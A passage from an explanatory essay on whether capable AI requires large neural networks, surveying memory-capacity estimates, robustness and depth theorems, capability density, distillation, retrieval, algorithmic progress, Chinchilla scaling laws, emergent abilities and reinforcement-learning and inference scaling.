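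A person can be intelligent without remembering the employers of 8 billion people, though. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used memory experiments to estimate that an adult retains about a billion bits. At 2 bits per parameter, that would fit in a network of 500 million parameters. His estimate is rough and may miss skills that people can't put into words, but even if it were ten times too low, the network would still be small.

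Allen-Zhu and Li believe that 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. They estimate that these sources total about 20 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, a guess of about 0.7 bits per word.

In practice a network may need to be much larger, because ordinary training wastes capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with seven times as much useless text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the networks stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the useless text. When the useful text began with a marker, much as a web address might identify a reliable site, they stored half as much.

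A limit on memory can also have benefits. Morris and colleagues mention a network of 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can hold 3.6 gigabytes, about one two-thousandth of the text. In their own experiments, networks memorized text until they were full and only then relied more on general patterns.

### Fitting data smoothly

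A theorem in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) gives another reason to expect large networks. Suppose a network learns from n examples, each a list of d numbers with a label. Fitting all the labels takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. But such a fit may be jagged, so that an invisible change to a picture changes the network's answer. A smooth fit takes about n × d parameters.

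They measure smoothness by L, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem is

$$L \gtrsim \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{N}}$$

where σ² is the amount of random noise in the labels and ε is how far the network's average squared error falls below that noise. To keep L from growing with the data, N has to grow in proportion to nd.

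The proof is a counting argument. It starts with one smooth function, chosen before the data are drawn, and random labels of +1 or −1. In many dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, so it can't be near +1 at half of the random inputs and near −1 at the rest. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A network with N parameters can represent roughly e^N noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if N is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

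Bubeck and Sellke compared the theorem with experiments on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images. Each image has 784 pixels, but most combinations of pixels don't look like digits, so they assumed an effective dimension of between 15 and 150. By the theorem, a network would then need one to ten million parameters. In earlier experiments by another group, networks became good at resisting small changes to an image at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as in the networks then being trained to be robust. Bubeck and Sellke call all of this highly speculative.

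The theorem also assumes that the inputs are spread out in a particular way, called isoperimetry, which makes smooth functions nearly constant. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops this assumption and gets a weaker bound, under which about n parameters may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends the law to other ways of measuring error.

More importantly, the theorem is hard to apply here because language models don't fit their training data as closely as it assumes. The network with 8 billion parameters was trained on nearly 2,000 tokens per parameter, so it could not have fitted them all, even with a function that wasn't smooth. The theorem is good evidence that a classifier needs many parameters if it has to fit noisy labels and also resist small changes to its inputs, but it is weak evidence about intelligence in general. A developer can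 also avoid needing so many parameters by stopping training before the network starts to fit the noise.

### What a network can compute in one pass

Depth also limits what a network can compute. Because each layer needs the output of the one before it, a network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of successive steps. Some problems seem to need more steps as they get longer.

One test problem is to work out where each of five cups ends up after a series of shuffles. A network could combine the shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. If each layer does one round, 1,000 shuffles take ten layers and a million take 20. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a transformer with fixed depth and limited precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Most complexity theorists believe that the cup problem, with no limit on the number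 of shuffles, lies outside this class, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, no fixed number of layers is enough for any number of shuffles, even with a reasonable amount of extra width.

This seems to favor large networks, which usually have more layers. But a language model can write out intermediate steps and read them back. If it writes down the order of the cups after each shuffle, it needs only that order and the next shuffle to find the new order. Five cups have 120 possible orders and there are 120 possible shuffles, so each step is a lookup in a table with 14,400 entries. Storing that table takes about 100,000 bits, or 50,000 parameters at 2 bits each, however long the game lasts.

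Merrill and Sabharwal later proved a general version. If a fixed-depth transformer can write a number of steps that grows as some power of the problem's length, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in a comparable time. This is slower, because 1,000 shuffles take 1,000 passes through the network instead of one. Their proof shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may fail to find them. Still, the depth limit makes a large network necessary only if the machine has to answer immediately.

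### Smaller networks with the same scores

The size needed for a given benchmark score has fallen quickly. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{parameters a reference network would need for the same score}}{\text{actual parameters}}$$

A network's density is the number of parameters a reference network would need to match its performance, divided by the number it actually has. A network of 4 billion parameters with a density of 3 therefore does as well as a reference network of 12 billion. To estimate the equivalent reference size, researchers trained small reference networks with 5 million to 830 million parameters and fitted a formula for how their loss falls with size and data. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to scores on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning,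 mathematics and programming, and worked backwards from each model's score to the equivalent size.

Among 29 open models, the best density rose from under 0.1 in February 2023 to about 3 in 2024, doubling every 3.3 months. A later version of the analysis covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

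This rate is hard to believe as a general rule. The reference networks are much smaller than most of the models, so the method extrapolates a long way. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers' training data includes material similar to the benchmarks, which raises scores without raising ability. One of their main examples is their own team's MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter network that matched a 7-billion-parameter one released four months earlier.

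Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives a slower example, in which a network with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. At that rate, the network size needed for the same score halves about every 11 months. Halving every 3.5 months would have made the network over a thousand times smaller in three years, instead of ten times smaller. The example doesn't refute the faster rate, because an even smaller network might also have matched the older one, but it is a safer guide to how much has changed on a broad exam.

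Much of the reduction in size came from longer training. The largest of Meta's first Llama models, from February 2023, had 65 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and scored 63.4% on MMLU. A Llama 3 model from 2024 had only 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens and scored 66.6%. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, training took 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP for the older network and 7.2 × 10^23 for the newer one, so Meta used about 30% more compute to train a network one-eighth the size. Xiao and colleagues likewise attribute most of the rise in density to more and better data. The reduction in size is therefore good evidence against the need for a large network, but it is not evidence that training now takes little compute.

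Models' knowledge of facts has not followed the trend. Bojie Li wrote 1,400 questions about increasingly obscure facts, such as the founding years of little-known institutions, and tested open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. Among models of equal size, newer ones did no better than older ones.

In *Or, did a chief scientist of an AI assistant startup conclusively show*, Benjamin and Lawrence reran an earlier version of the study and found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code had scored small models too generously. Correcting both problems lowered the estimated size of GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, which they took as a sign that neither number is reliable. But the flat trend in factual recall, which the counting argument predicts,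 held up in every check they made.

Bojie Li concludes that reasoning can be compressed into a smaller network but arbitrary facts can't. In mixture-of-experts networks, total parameters predicted factual recall scores better than active parameters did, so the claim that recall needs a large network should refer to total size.

### Small networks made from large ones

Developers often make a small network by shrinking a large one. In pruning, they remove the connections that matter least and then train the rest a little more. In 2015 Song Han and colleagues cut AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million this way without losing accuracy. About nine-tenths of its parameters were therefore unnecessary for recognizing pictures, at least after training.

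Connections that can be removed after training may still have been useful during it. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin pruned trained image networks to a fifth of their size or less, reset the remaining connections to their original starting values, and trained the small network alone. It matched the large one, but did worse when they gave the same connections new random starting values. One interpretation is that a large network contains many possible small ones, and its size improves the odds that one of them has starting values that train well. But Frankle and Carbin could identify that small network only by training the large one first.

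In distillation, a small network, the student, learns to copy the outputs of a large one, the teacher. At each position in the text, the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token, which is much more information than the single token that actually came next.

Neither method saves parameters without drawbacks. Xiao and colleagues compared several compressed language models with their parents, and only one, Google's Gemma-2-9B, had a higher density than its parent. They suspect that developers had not trained the compressed models for long enough. For networks that must fit noisy data smoothly, Bubeck and Sellke proved that distillation can reduce the number of parameters their law requires by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the teacher's size.

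If a small network learned from a large one, its success shows that a small network can do the task, but not that anyone could have produced that network without the large one. The same applies when a large network wrote or selected the training data. This case is easy to overlook because the small network appears to have trained from scratch.

But a small network does not necessarily need a large teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* found that distillation is worthwhile if the teacher already exists or will have many students. If a teacher must be trained for just one student, using the whole compute budget to train the small network directly generally gives a lower loss. By that measure, the small network needs a lot of compute, and the large network is mostly a convenient way to supply part of it. This result is about loss, however, and might not hold for every ability.

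### The Tiny Recursive Model

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, introduced in *Less is More* (2025), is a very small network that was trained without a larger network as its teacher. It solves ARC puzzles, which show a few pairs of colored grids that follow a hidden rule and require the solver to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the model has 7 million parameters and solved 45% of the test puzzles in the first ARC set and 8% in the harder second set. In 2025 this was better than many language models with thousands of times as many parameters, though leading AI systems have since scored far higher.

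The network keeps a draft answer and a block of working notes, both as lists of numbers. It updates the notes several times, using the puzzle, the draft and the previous notes, and then updates the draft. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, so it can correct earlier mistakes. Because it reuses the same few layers, it can perform many steps in sequence without separate parameters for each one. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) compares the network with its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had 27 million parameters in two separate networks and scored 40.3% on the first set. Using one network to update both the notes and the draft made the model smaller and better.

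If intelligence means broad competence, though, the Tiny Recursive Model has as little of it as a chess computer. It solves only this one kind of puzzle and can't read a sentence. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it only on such puzzles, including the worked examples that come with the test puzzles.

That reply is right about intelligence, but the model is still a counterexample to a narrower claim that many people found plausible, that abstract puzzles of this kind require a large network. Could a collection of such specialists be intelligent? A thousand of them would have only 7 billion parameters in total, but somebody would have to build a training set for each one, and a task that nobody had anticipated would need another specialist.

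### Knowledge outside the network

A network can also store facts outside its parameters. The biographies of 8 billion people would need 190 billion parameters, but they take up only 48 gigabytes in an ordinary file, and changing an entry there requires no training.

In 2021 researchers at DeepMind built RETRO, a network of 7.5 billion parameters that looks up similar passages in a database of 2 trillion tokens while it predicts text. It predicted text from a large collection of documents about as well as GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Some of the gain came from test passages that overlapped with the database, so the comparison overstates RETRO's performance. Today's AI systems search the web and run programs, so they also don't have to store every fact or do long arithmetic internally.

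Mathematicians have found universal computers that use a fixed table of just 30 entries to run any program written on a long enough tape. A tiny network could learn that table and, in principle, run anything given enough external memory and time, including a simulation of a trillion-parameter network stored on the tape. So the strict claim that the network itself must be large is false. However, the information must still be stored somewhere, and such a machine would be extremely slow.

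A network with access to an encyclopedia must still interpret the question, choose what to look up and detect when an article is wrong or irrelevant. The knowledge needed for these tasks has to be in its parameters. Bojie Li divides a network's parameters into those for facts, procedures and language, but nobody can yet measure the size of each share, so nobody knows how small a network could be if all its facts were stored outside it.

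### Whether better algorithms help small networks

Research on algorithmic progress usually measures training compute instead of network size. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) used published results since 2012 to estimate that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be from five to 14 months. By the square-root rule, the network size needed would halve about every 16 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025), which combined many benchmarks into one scale, found a somewhat faster rate.

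Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that small networks benefited less from these savings than large ones. They calculate that the 2024 estimate implies a 22,000-fold total gain between 2012 and 2023. When they tested the main inventions of the period on small networks and added inventions from other studies, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain.

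Most of the missing gain came from changes whose benefits grow with scale. The largest was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Another was a better balance between network size and training data. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithms improved by a factor in the tens of thousands for developers at the frontier, but at closer to the pace of hardware for small networks.

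The disagreement comes down to one line of algebra. Suppose that capability grows with training compute C as

$$\text{capability} = k \log C + b$$

An algorithm that raises b saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, while one that raises k saves a larger proportion as C grows. Suppose two designs do equally well with 10^15 FLOP, but the newer one has a k that is 20% higher. The older design then needs 2.5 times as much compute to match the newer one at 10^17 FLOP, and 100 times as much at 10^25 FLOP.

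Ho and colleagues considered changes of the second kind in 2024 and judged them negligible, because including them did not improve their model's fit to the data. The question is hard to settle with their data, since newer networks were also larger. Gundlach and colleagues ran a better test, using experiments in which they could change one thing at a time, though their figures for the frontier still depend on extrapolation. Ho and colleagues left the possibility open in their 2025 paper. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that progress so far has mostly favored large scales, and considers an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping until developers have enough compute to use them.

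The experiments help explain why small networks' scores rose. If algorithms for small networks improved only slowly, then most of the gain probably came from longer training, better data and large teacher networks, as the Llama comparison also suggests.

They also support Moravec's argument that fast machines help people find good methods. A researcher who could train only small networks would have seen little advantage in the transformer and might reasonably have dropped it. Gundlach and colleagues likewise argue that future limits on compute would make it harder to discover better algorithms as well as to use them.

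### Which versions survive

The claim that intelligence needs a large network holds without qualification for one task, recalling a huge number of arbitrary facts without looking them up. This is a requirement for an encyclopedia but not for intelligence, since people don't meet it.

No argument shows that a system with human-level abilities needs a large network to run. The smoothness theorem doesn't describe language models, a network can get around the depth limit by writing out steps, and the facts that one person remembers would fit in a small network. But nobody has built a small network with human-level abilities, and the minimum size could be anywhere from under a billion parameters to far more than today's largest networks have.

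The evidence better supports the weaker claim that training a system with broad ability has taken a large amount of compute, which developers can spend on a large network or on training a small one for longer. It is hard to tell whether developing such systems also required large networks, because today's small networks use methods and data that came from large ones and are often trained on their outputs. A fair test would be to train a small network on text that no AI system had written or selected, give it tools and as much compute as a large network, and compare the two on new tasks. Even then, the small network would use a design that had proved successful at large scale.

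## What scaling laws show about larger networks

Larger networks predict text better. Their loss, which is the average error in predicting the next token, falls regularly enough with size for scaling laws to forecast it. But the training data limit how much a network can gain from extra size. In the best-known test, a network with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion, mainly because it had trained on almost five times as much text. It is much harder to forecast which abilities a network will have at a given loss.

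### Power laws in four fields

Some of the earliest broad measurements came from Baidu, the Chinese internet company. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, studied translation, language modeling, image recognition and speech recognition. They trained networks on samples of the data, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the best network at every step. This took about 50 years of GPU time. In all four fields, the error fell as a power of the number of training examples, $m$:

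$$\text{error} \approx a\,m^{-b}$$

Under a power law, each doubling of the data removes the same fraction of the error, and the exponent $b$ determines that fraction. The last column of the table shows how much more data it would take to halve the error if the trend continued.

| Task | Exponent $b$ | Error removed by doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting words | 0.066 | 4% | 39,000 times as much |
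| Predicting characters | 0.094 | 6% | 1,600 times |
| Translation | 0.128 | 8% | 220 times |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 19% | 10 times |
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 19% | 9 times |

Theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, so the error of real networks fell much more slowly with added data than expected. A better design usually lowered the error by the same proportion at every data size and did not change the exponent. For example, two quite different networks for predicting words had exponents within about 1% of each other. But Gundlach and colleagues later found that the transformer's advantage over the older LSTM grows with scale.

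The power law also fails when there is too little data, or more than the network can use. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the image networks did no better than guessing. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of recordings, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours. Networks therefore had to be larger to benefit from more data, but the necessary size grew more slowly than the data. For predicting words, ten times more data needed a network about five times larger.

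### Size or data

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, from OpenAI, extended these measurements to transformers. Its experiments covered networks from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, not counting the vocabulary table, and from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. When neither data nor training time held the network back, the loss followed

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8 \times 10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

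so doubling the number of parameters reduced the loss by about 5%. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Networks of the same size could differ greatly in depth and width, and their losses still varied by only a few percent.

The OpenAI team concluded that a developer with ten times more compute should make the network 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more data. For the next two years, most developers followed this approach and trained ever larger networks on about 300 billion tokens each.

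In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind found that the best network size grows more slowly with compute than OpenAI had estimated. They trained over 400 networks with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed nine compute budgets and tried several network sizes at each. The loss was lowest at an intermediate size, because a network that was too small could not make good use of the data and one that was too large used up the budget before it had been trained on enough text. The best size grew with compute as $C^{0.49}$, which is the basis of the square-root rule for network size. OpenAI's exponent was 0.73. For a hundred times more compute, DeepMind's exponent gives a network about 10 times larger and OpenAI's gives one about 29 times larger.

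Most of the disagreement seems to come from the learning rate, which is the size of each adjustment to the parameters. Developers reduce it gradually during training, which works best if the reduction ends when the data runs out. OpenAI used the same schedule for every network and measured the losses for shorter training partway through longer runs, before the learning rate had come down. This made those losses too high, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that it contributed to OpenAI's preference for larger networks. Most of OpenAI's networks were also much smaller than DeepMind's, often under 100 million parameters. DeepMind repeated its own analysis on two other datasets and got exponents of 0.50 for web text and 0.53 for computer code.

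### The Chinchilla formula

The DeepMind team also fitted one formula to all its results:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The first term, $E$, is the loss of a perfect predictor. It is above zero because the preceding text doesn't determine which of several reasonable words a writer will choose. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, and would remain even with unlimited data. The third is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens. The published constants are $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. With these values, halving the second term requires a network 7.7 times as large, and halving the third requires 12 times as much data.

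DeepMind's largest language model at the time was Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. For Gopher the formula gives

$$1.69 + 0.0521 + 0.2511 \approx 1.993$$

Gopher's shortage of data therefore cost it nearly five times as much as its limited size. The team estimated that the best network for the same compute would have between 40 billion and 70 billion parameters. They built one with 70 billion, called it Chinchilla, and trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives

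$$1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 \approx 1.937$$

A loss of $L$ means that the network typically gives the correct next token a probability of about $e^{-L}$, which is 14.4% for Chinchilla and 13.6% for Gopher. Although these probabilities are close, Chinchilla was clearly better on tests. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did worse in only four of the subjects. It also did better on all but four of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and took about a quarter as much computation to run.

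The comparison is imperfect. Chinchilla used a better version of gradient descent, and because it trained on so much more text, it was more likely to have seen some of the test material. It also used about 17% more compute by the formula $C \approx 6ND$. Even allowing for these differences, the result is evidence against the idea that the larger network should win.

### An infinitely large network

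With the published constants, even an infinitely large network trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a higher loss than Chinchilla. As $N$ grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and the loss on Gopher's data falls toward 1.69 + 0.251 = 1.941, which is still above Chinchilla's 1.937.

This result does not hold once the constants are corrected. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did not have DeepMind's data, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a chart in DeepMind's paper, reading each network's loss from the color of its dot. They found that the published formula fitted these runs badly, for two reasons. DeepMind had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. Its fitting program had also stopped too early, as one of the DeepMind paper's lead authors later confirmed.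 The published constants were also inconsistent with the team's own advice, since they implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while Chinchilla used 20 and the refitted formula gives about 20.

The table shows the results with each set of constants. The last column is the size a network trained on Gopher's data would need to be to match Chinchilla's loss.

| Constants | Gopher | Chinchilla | Infinite network, Gopher's data | Size needed to match Chinchilla |
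|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.993 | 1.937 | 1.941 | impossible |
| Published, before rounding | 1.967 | 1.921 | 1.914 | 120 trillion |
| Refit | 2.000 | 1.974 | 1.949 | 2.2 trillion |

The answer ranges from impossible to 2.2 trillion parameters, so no single row is reliable. The refit's estimate of $B$ is also uncertain, at 2,085 with a standard error of 1,293.

Two conclusions hold with all three sets of constants. First, the amount of training data sets a minimum loss that a larger network can't get below. Making Gopher infinitely large would have lowered its loss by only about 0.05. Second, Gopher would have gained more from training on as much data as Chinchilla than from unlimited size. Training it on 1.4 trillion tokens, as Chinchilla was, would have lowered its loss by between 0.057 and 0.088, for less than five times the compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*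 also includes a minimum loss set by data. The minimum assumes that the network sees each piece of text about once, because DeepMind did not test repeated passes through the same data.

The formula is therefore evidence against the claim that size alone is enough, though it is more favorable to the claim that increasing size, data and compute together is enough.

### Loss and abilities

A network could fully learn arithmetic without visibly changing the smooth loss curve, because the loss is an average over every token in the test text and most tokens have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a network's probability of getting it right rises from 10% to nearly 100%. The loss on those tokens falls by $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, but the average falls by only 0.00023, which is about 250 times smaller than the difference in loss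 between Gopher and Chinchilla calculated from the published constants.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* where an ability seemed to appear suddenly. They called an ability emergent if larger networks had it but smaller ones didn't, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller networks' results. GPT-3's smaller versions got almost no three-digit sums right, but the version with 13 billion parameters could do some of them. LaMDA, a Google model, needed 68 billion. An appendix listed 137 such abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025).

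Results on the Word in Context test are good evidence for scale. The test asks a network to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given a single example, and OpenAI suggested that its design might be at fault. Google's PaLM later did better than chance with a similar design, but with 540 billion parameters and about eight times as much training compute as GPT-3.

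The thresholds are not fixed, though. Among early models, Gopher clearly beat guessing on MMLU only at 280 billion parameters, and Chinchilla only at 70 billion. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters has since scored about as well as Chinchilla. All three used between 5 × 10^23 and about 7 × 10^23 FLOP in training, so in this example compute explains the results better than size. Wei and colleagues warned that better data could lower a threshold. They also described a method of training networks to follow instructions that helped only those with around 100 billion parameters, but another group soon made it work in smaller ones.

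### Whether the jumps are real

A year later, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford offered a simpler explanation. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose that an answer has ten tokens, the network gets each one right with probability $p$, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. Then the score is $p^{10}$:

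| Each token correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

As networks grow, the number of correct tokens rises steadily, but the number of fully correct answers stays flat for a long time and then rises steeply. Any pass mark can make steady progress look sudden in this way. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that combining easy and hard questions in one score can also create an apparent threshold.

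Wei and colleagues had already noticed that in six BIG-bench tasks, the networks gave the correct answers steadily higher probabilities while their scores stayed near zero or chance. But they thought this was at best part of the explanation for the jumps, because some occurred on tests where the network only had to choose between a few options.

Later work supports both sides to some extent. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored networks on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam by the probability they gave to the correct choice and by the Brier score, which measures the error in their predicted probabilities. Neither measure has a pass mark, yet on both, performance began to improve only after the training loss fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that luck also plays a part. Its experiments used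 many networks of each size, trained to add numbers and differing only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. At many sizes, some networks could handle longer sums than they had trained on, others could not, and few were in between. A researcher who trains one network per size may therefore see a sudden jump just because the larger one was lucky.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, which seems right. The objection about metrics is strongest against the idea that abilities appear without any gradual improvement beforehand. It matters less to someone who needs the whole answer to be correct, and a smooth measure helps a forecaster only if somebody thought to track it in advance.

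Test scores can also depart from a simple trend without jumping suddenly. Some get worse as networks grow, and others get worse and then recover. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found no predictable law in most cases, even with the same training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that 39% of the tasks in that study scaled reliably. The 2025 study reused other groups' networks, and its conclusion might change with better measurements.

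Forecasters can do better by first predicting loss from compute, then predicting test score from loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that supports the second step. Networks with the same loss had similar abilities, even if they differed in size or design, as long as they had trained on the same data. But a forecaster still has to know the shape of the curve relating loss to test score. If every network so far has a higher loss than the level at which an ability appears, the measurements may show only a flat line.

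### Why the loss follows a power law

Nobody has a complete explanation of the scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to theoretical results for simpler cases, in which both exponents would be 0.5. They measured 0.34 and 0.28, which are clearly lower, so this theory explains the form of the law better than it explains the size of the exponents.

Another theory starts from the fact that a few words and facts are very common and most are rare. Suppose that the item of rank $r$ appears with a frequency proportional to $r^{-(1+s)}$, and that a network of a given size learns the $K$ most common items. The remaining error comes from the items it has not learned:

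$$\int_K^{\infty} r^{-(1+s)}\,dr = \frac{K^{-s}}{s}$$

As networks grow, their loss falls roughly as a power law. Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested in 2023 that a network may learn many separate items, each all at once. This could explain how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly, because each item contributes very little to the average. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) worked out the mathematics for a simple language model that predicts each word from the one before. When they limited its capacity and gave its words realistic frequencies, the loss also followed a power law. Experiments on two collections of text closely matched their curves. However, a model that sees only one word of context is much simpler than a transformer.

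In 2020 Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan proposed that the exponent depends on the data's dimension $d$, the number of independent ways the data can vary. Covering a line twice as finely takes twice as many pieces, but covering a $d$-dimensional space twice as finely takes $2^d$ times as many. They predicted an exponent of about $4/d$, which fitted well on artificial problems where they could control $d$. The exponent of 0.076 for language would imply about 53 dimensions, but it is difficult to measure the dimension of real text independently.

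### Reinforcement learning

The laws so far describe the main training run, in which a network learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how this second stage scales. Most of their experiments trained a network of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 similar problems that they had set aside. The share of correct answers, $R$, followed an S-shaped curve:

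$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $R_0$ is the score before reinforcement learning, $A$ is the highest score the method can reach, $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the network has made half of its total gain, and $B$ is the exponent. ($A$ and $B$ are unrelated to the constants in the Chinchilla formula.) The exponent was about 2 for the best method and about 1.8 for a variant. With $B = 2$, reaching 90% of the total gain takes nine times as much compute as reaching 10%.

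A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the longest run correctly predicted the results up to 100,000, only twice as far as the measurements it was based on. The forecast for a mixture-of-experts network reached a little under three times as far, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours.

The ceiling depends on the method and the network. The best method leveled off at 61% correct. In an earlier version, using 32-bit numbers in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. The larger mixture-of-experts network had a much higher ceiling, and passed the smaller network's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This is good evidence that size still helps during reinforcement learning. But these ceilings come from fitted curves, and the test problems were of the same type as the training problems, so the ceilings are not general limits on what reinforcement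 learning can achieve.

### Inference compute

A developer can also get better answers from the same network by using more compute each time it runs, for example by letting it try a problem many times. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues found that an open model solved 15.9% of a set of real programming problems in one attempt and 56% when allowed 250. The share left unsolved fell from 84% to 44%, an average exponent of about 0.12, so each doubling of attempts removed on average about 8% of the remaining failures.

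This slow improvement is surprising at first. If a network solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that it fails $k$ times in a row is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks very quickly. But the problems are not equally difficult. If the values of $p$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\,dp = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

which is close to a power law with an exponent of 1. If more of the problems are nearly impossible for the network, the exponent is smaller. Schaeffer and another group of colleagues gave this explanation in 2025.

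Repeated attempts are useful only if something can pick out the right one. A programming problem comes with tests that a correct program should pass, but advice and essays have no such check.

The other method is to let the network reason for longer before it answers. Khatri and colleagues lengthened the network's output during reinforcement learning from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, which slowed learning at first but raised the final score. Their curve predicted that result too, though two lengths are too few to estimate an exponent for inference compute.

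### How far a forecast can reach

OpenAI made the best-known successful forecast. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy shortly after training began, using smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. Chinchilla was another success, since the largest of the nine compute budgets behind the square-root rule was about 1/190 of Gopher's. Both teams kept their methods nearly the same as they scaled up. Companies may also be less likely to publish forecasts that fail.

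Other evidence suggests that scaling laws can be unreliable. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that conclusions can change significantly depending on how researchers train the networks and fit the curves. *Skaling* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on several sets of training runs. Its errors far outside the range used for fitting were about three times as large as those inside the range in one set, and more than six times as large in another. DeepMind's results also curved slightly at large budgets, which suggests that the best networks may be even smaller than the rule implies.

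The laws therefore justify forecasting the loss for the same method and the same kind of data, within the measured range or fairly near it. Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that a network with 10 trillion parameters should train on 216 trillion tokens. Such a network would be over 600 times the size of the largest one they tested and would use more than 400 times as much data. The formula gives it a loss of 1.75 with the published constants and 1.84 with the refitted ones. The two versions differ by less than 0.01 for Gopher but by about 0.09 for this network, which is more than the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

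## Whether scale is enough

A larger network is not enough by itself. More of the training that produced GPT-3 still improves language models, but it probably accounts for only a small part of their progress since 2023. Better data, a new stage of training and longer reasoning account for more. These also use a lot of computing, so whether scale is enough depends on what people count as scale.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

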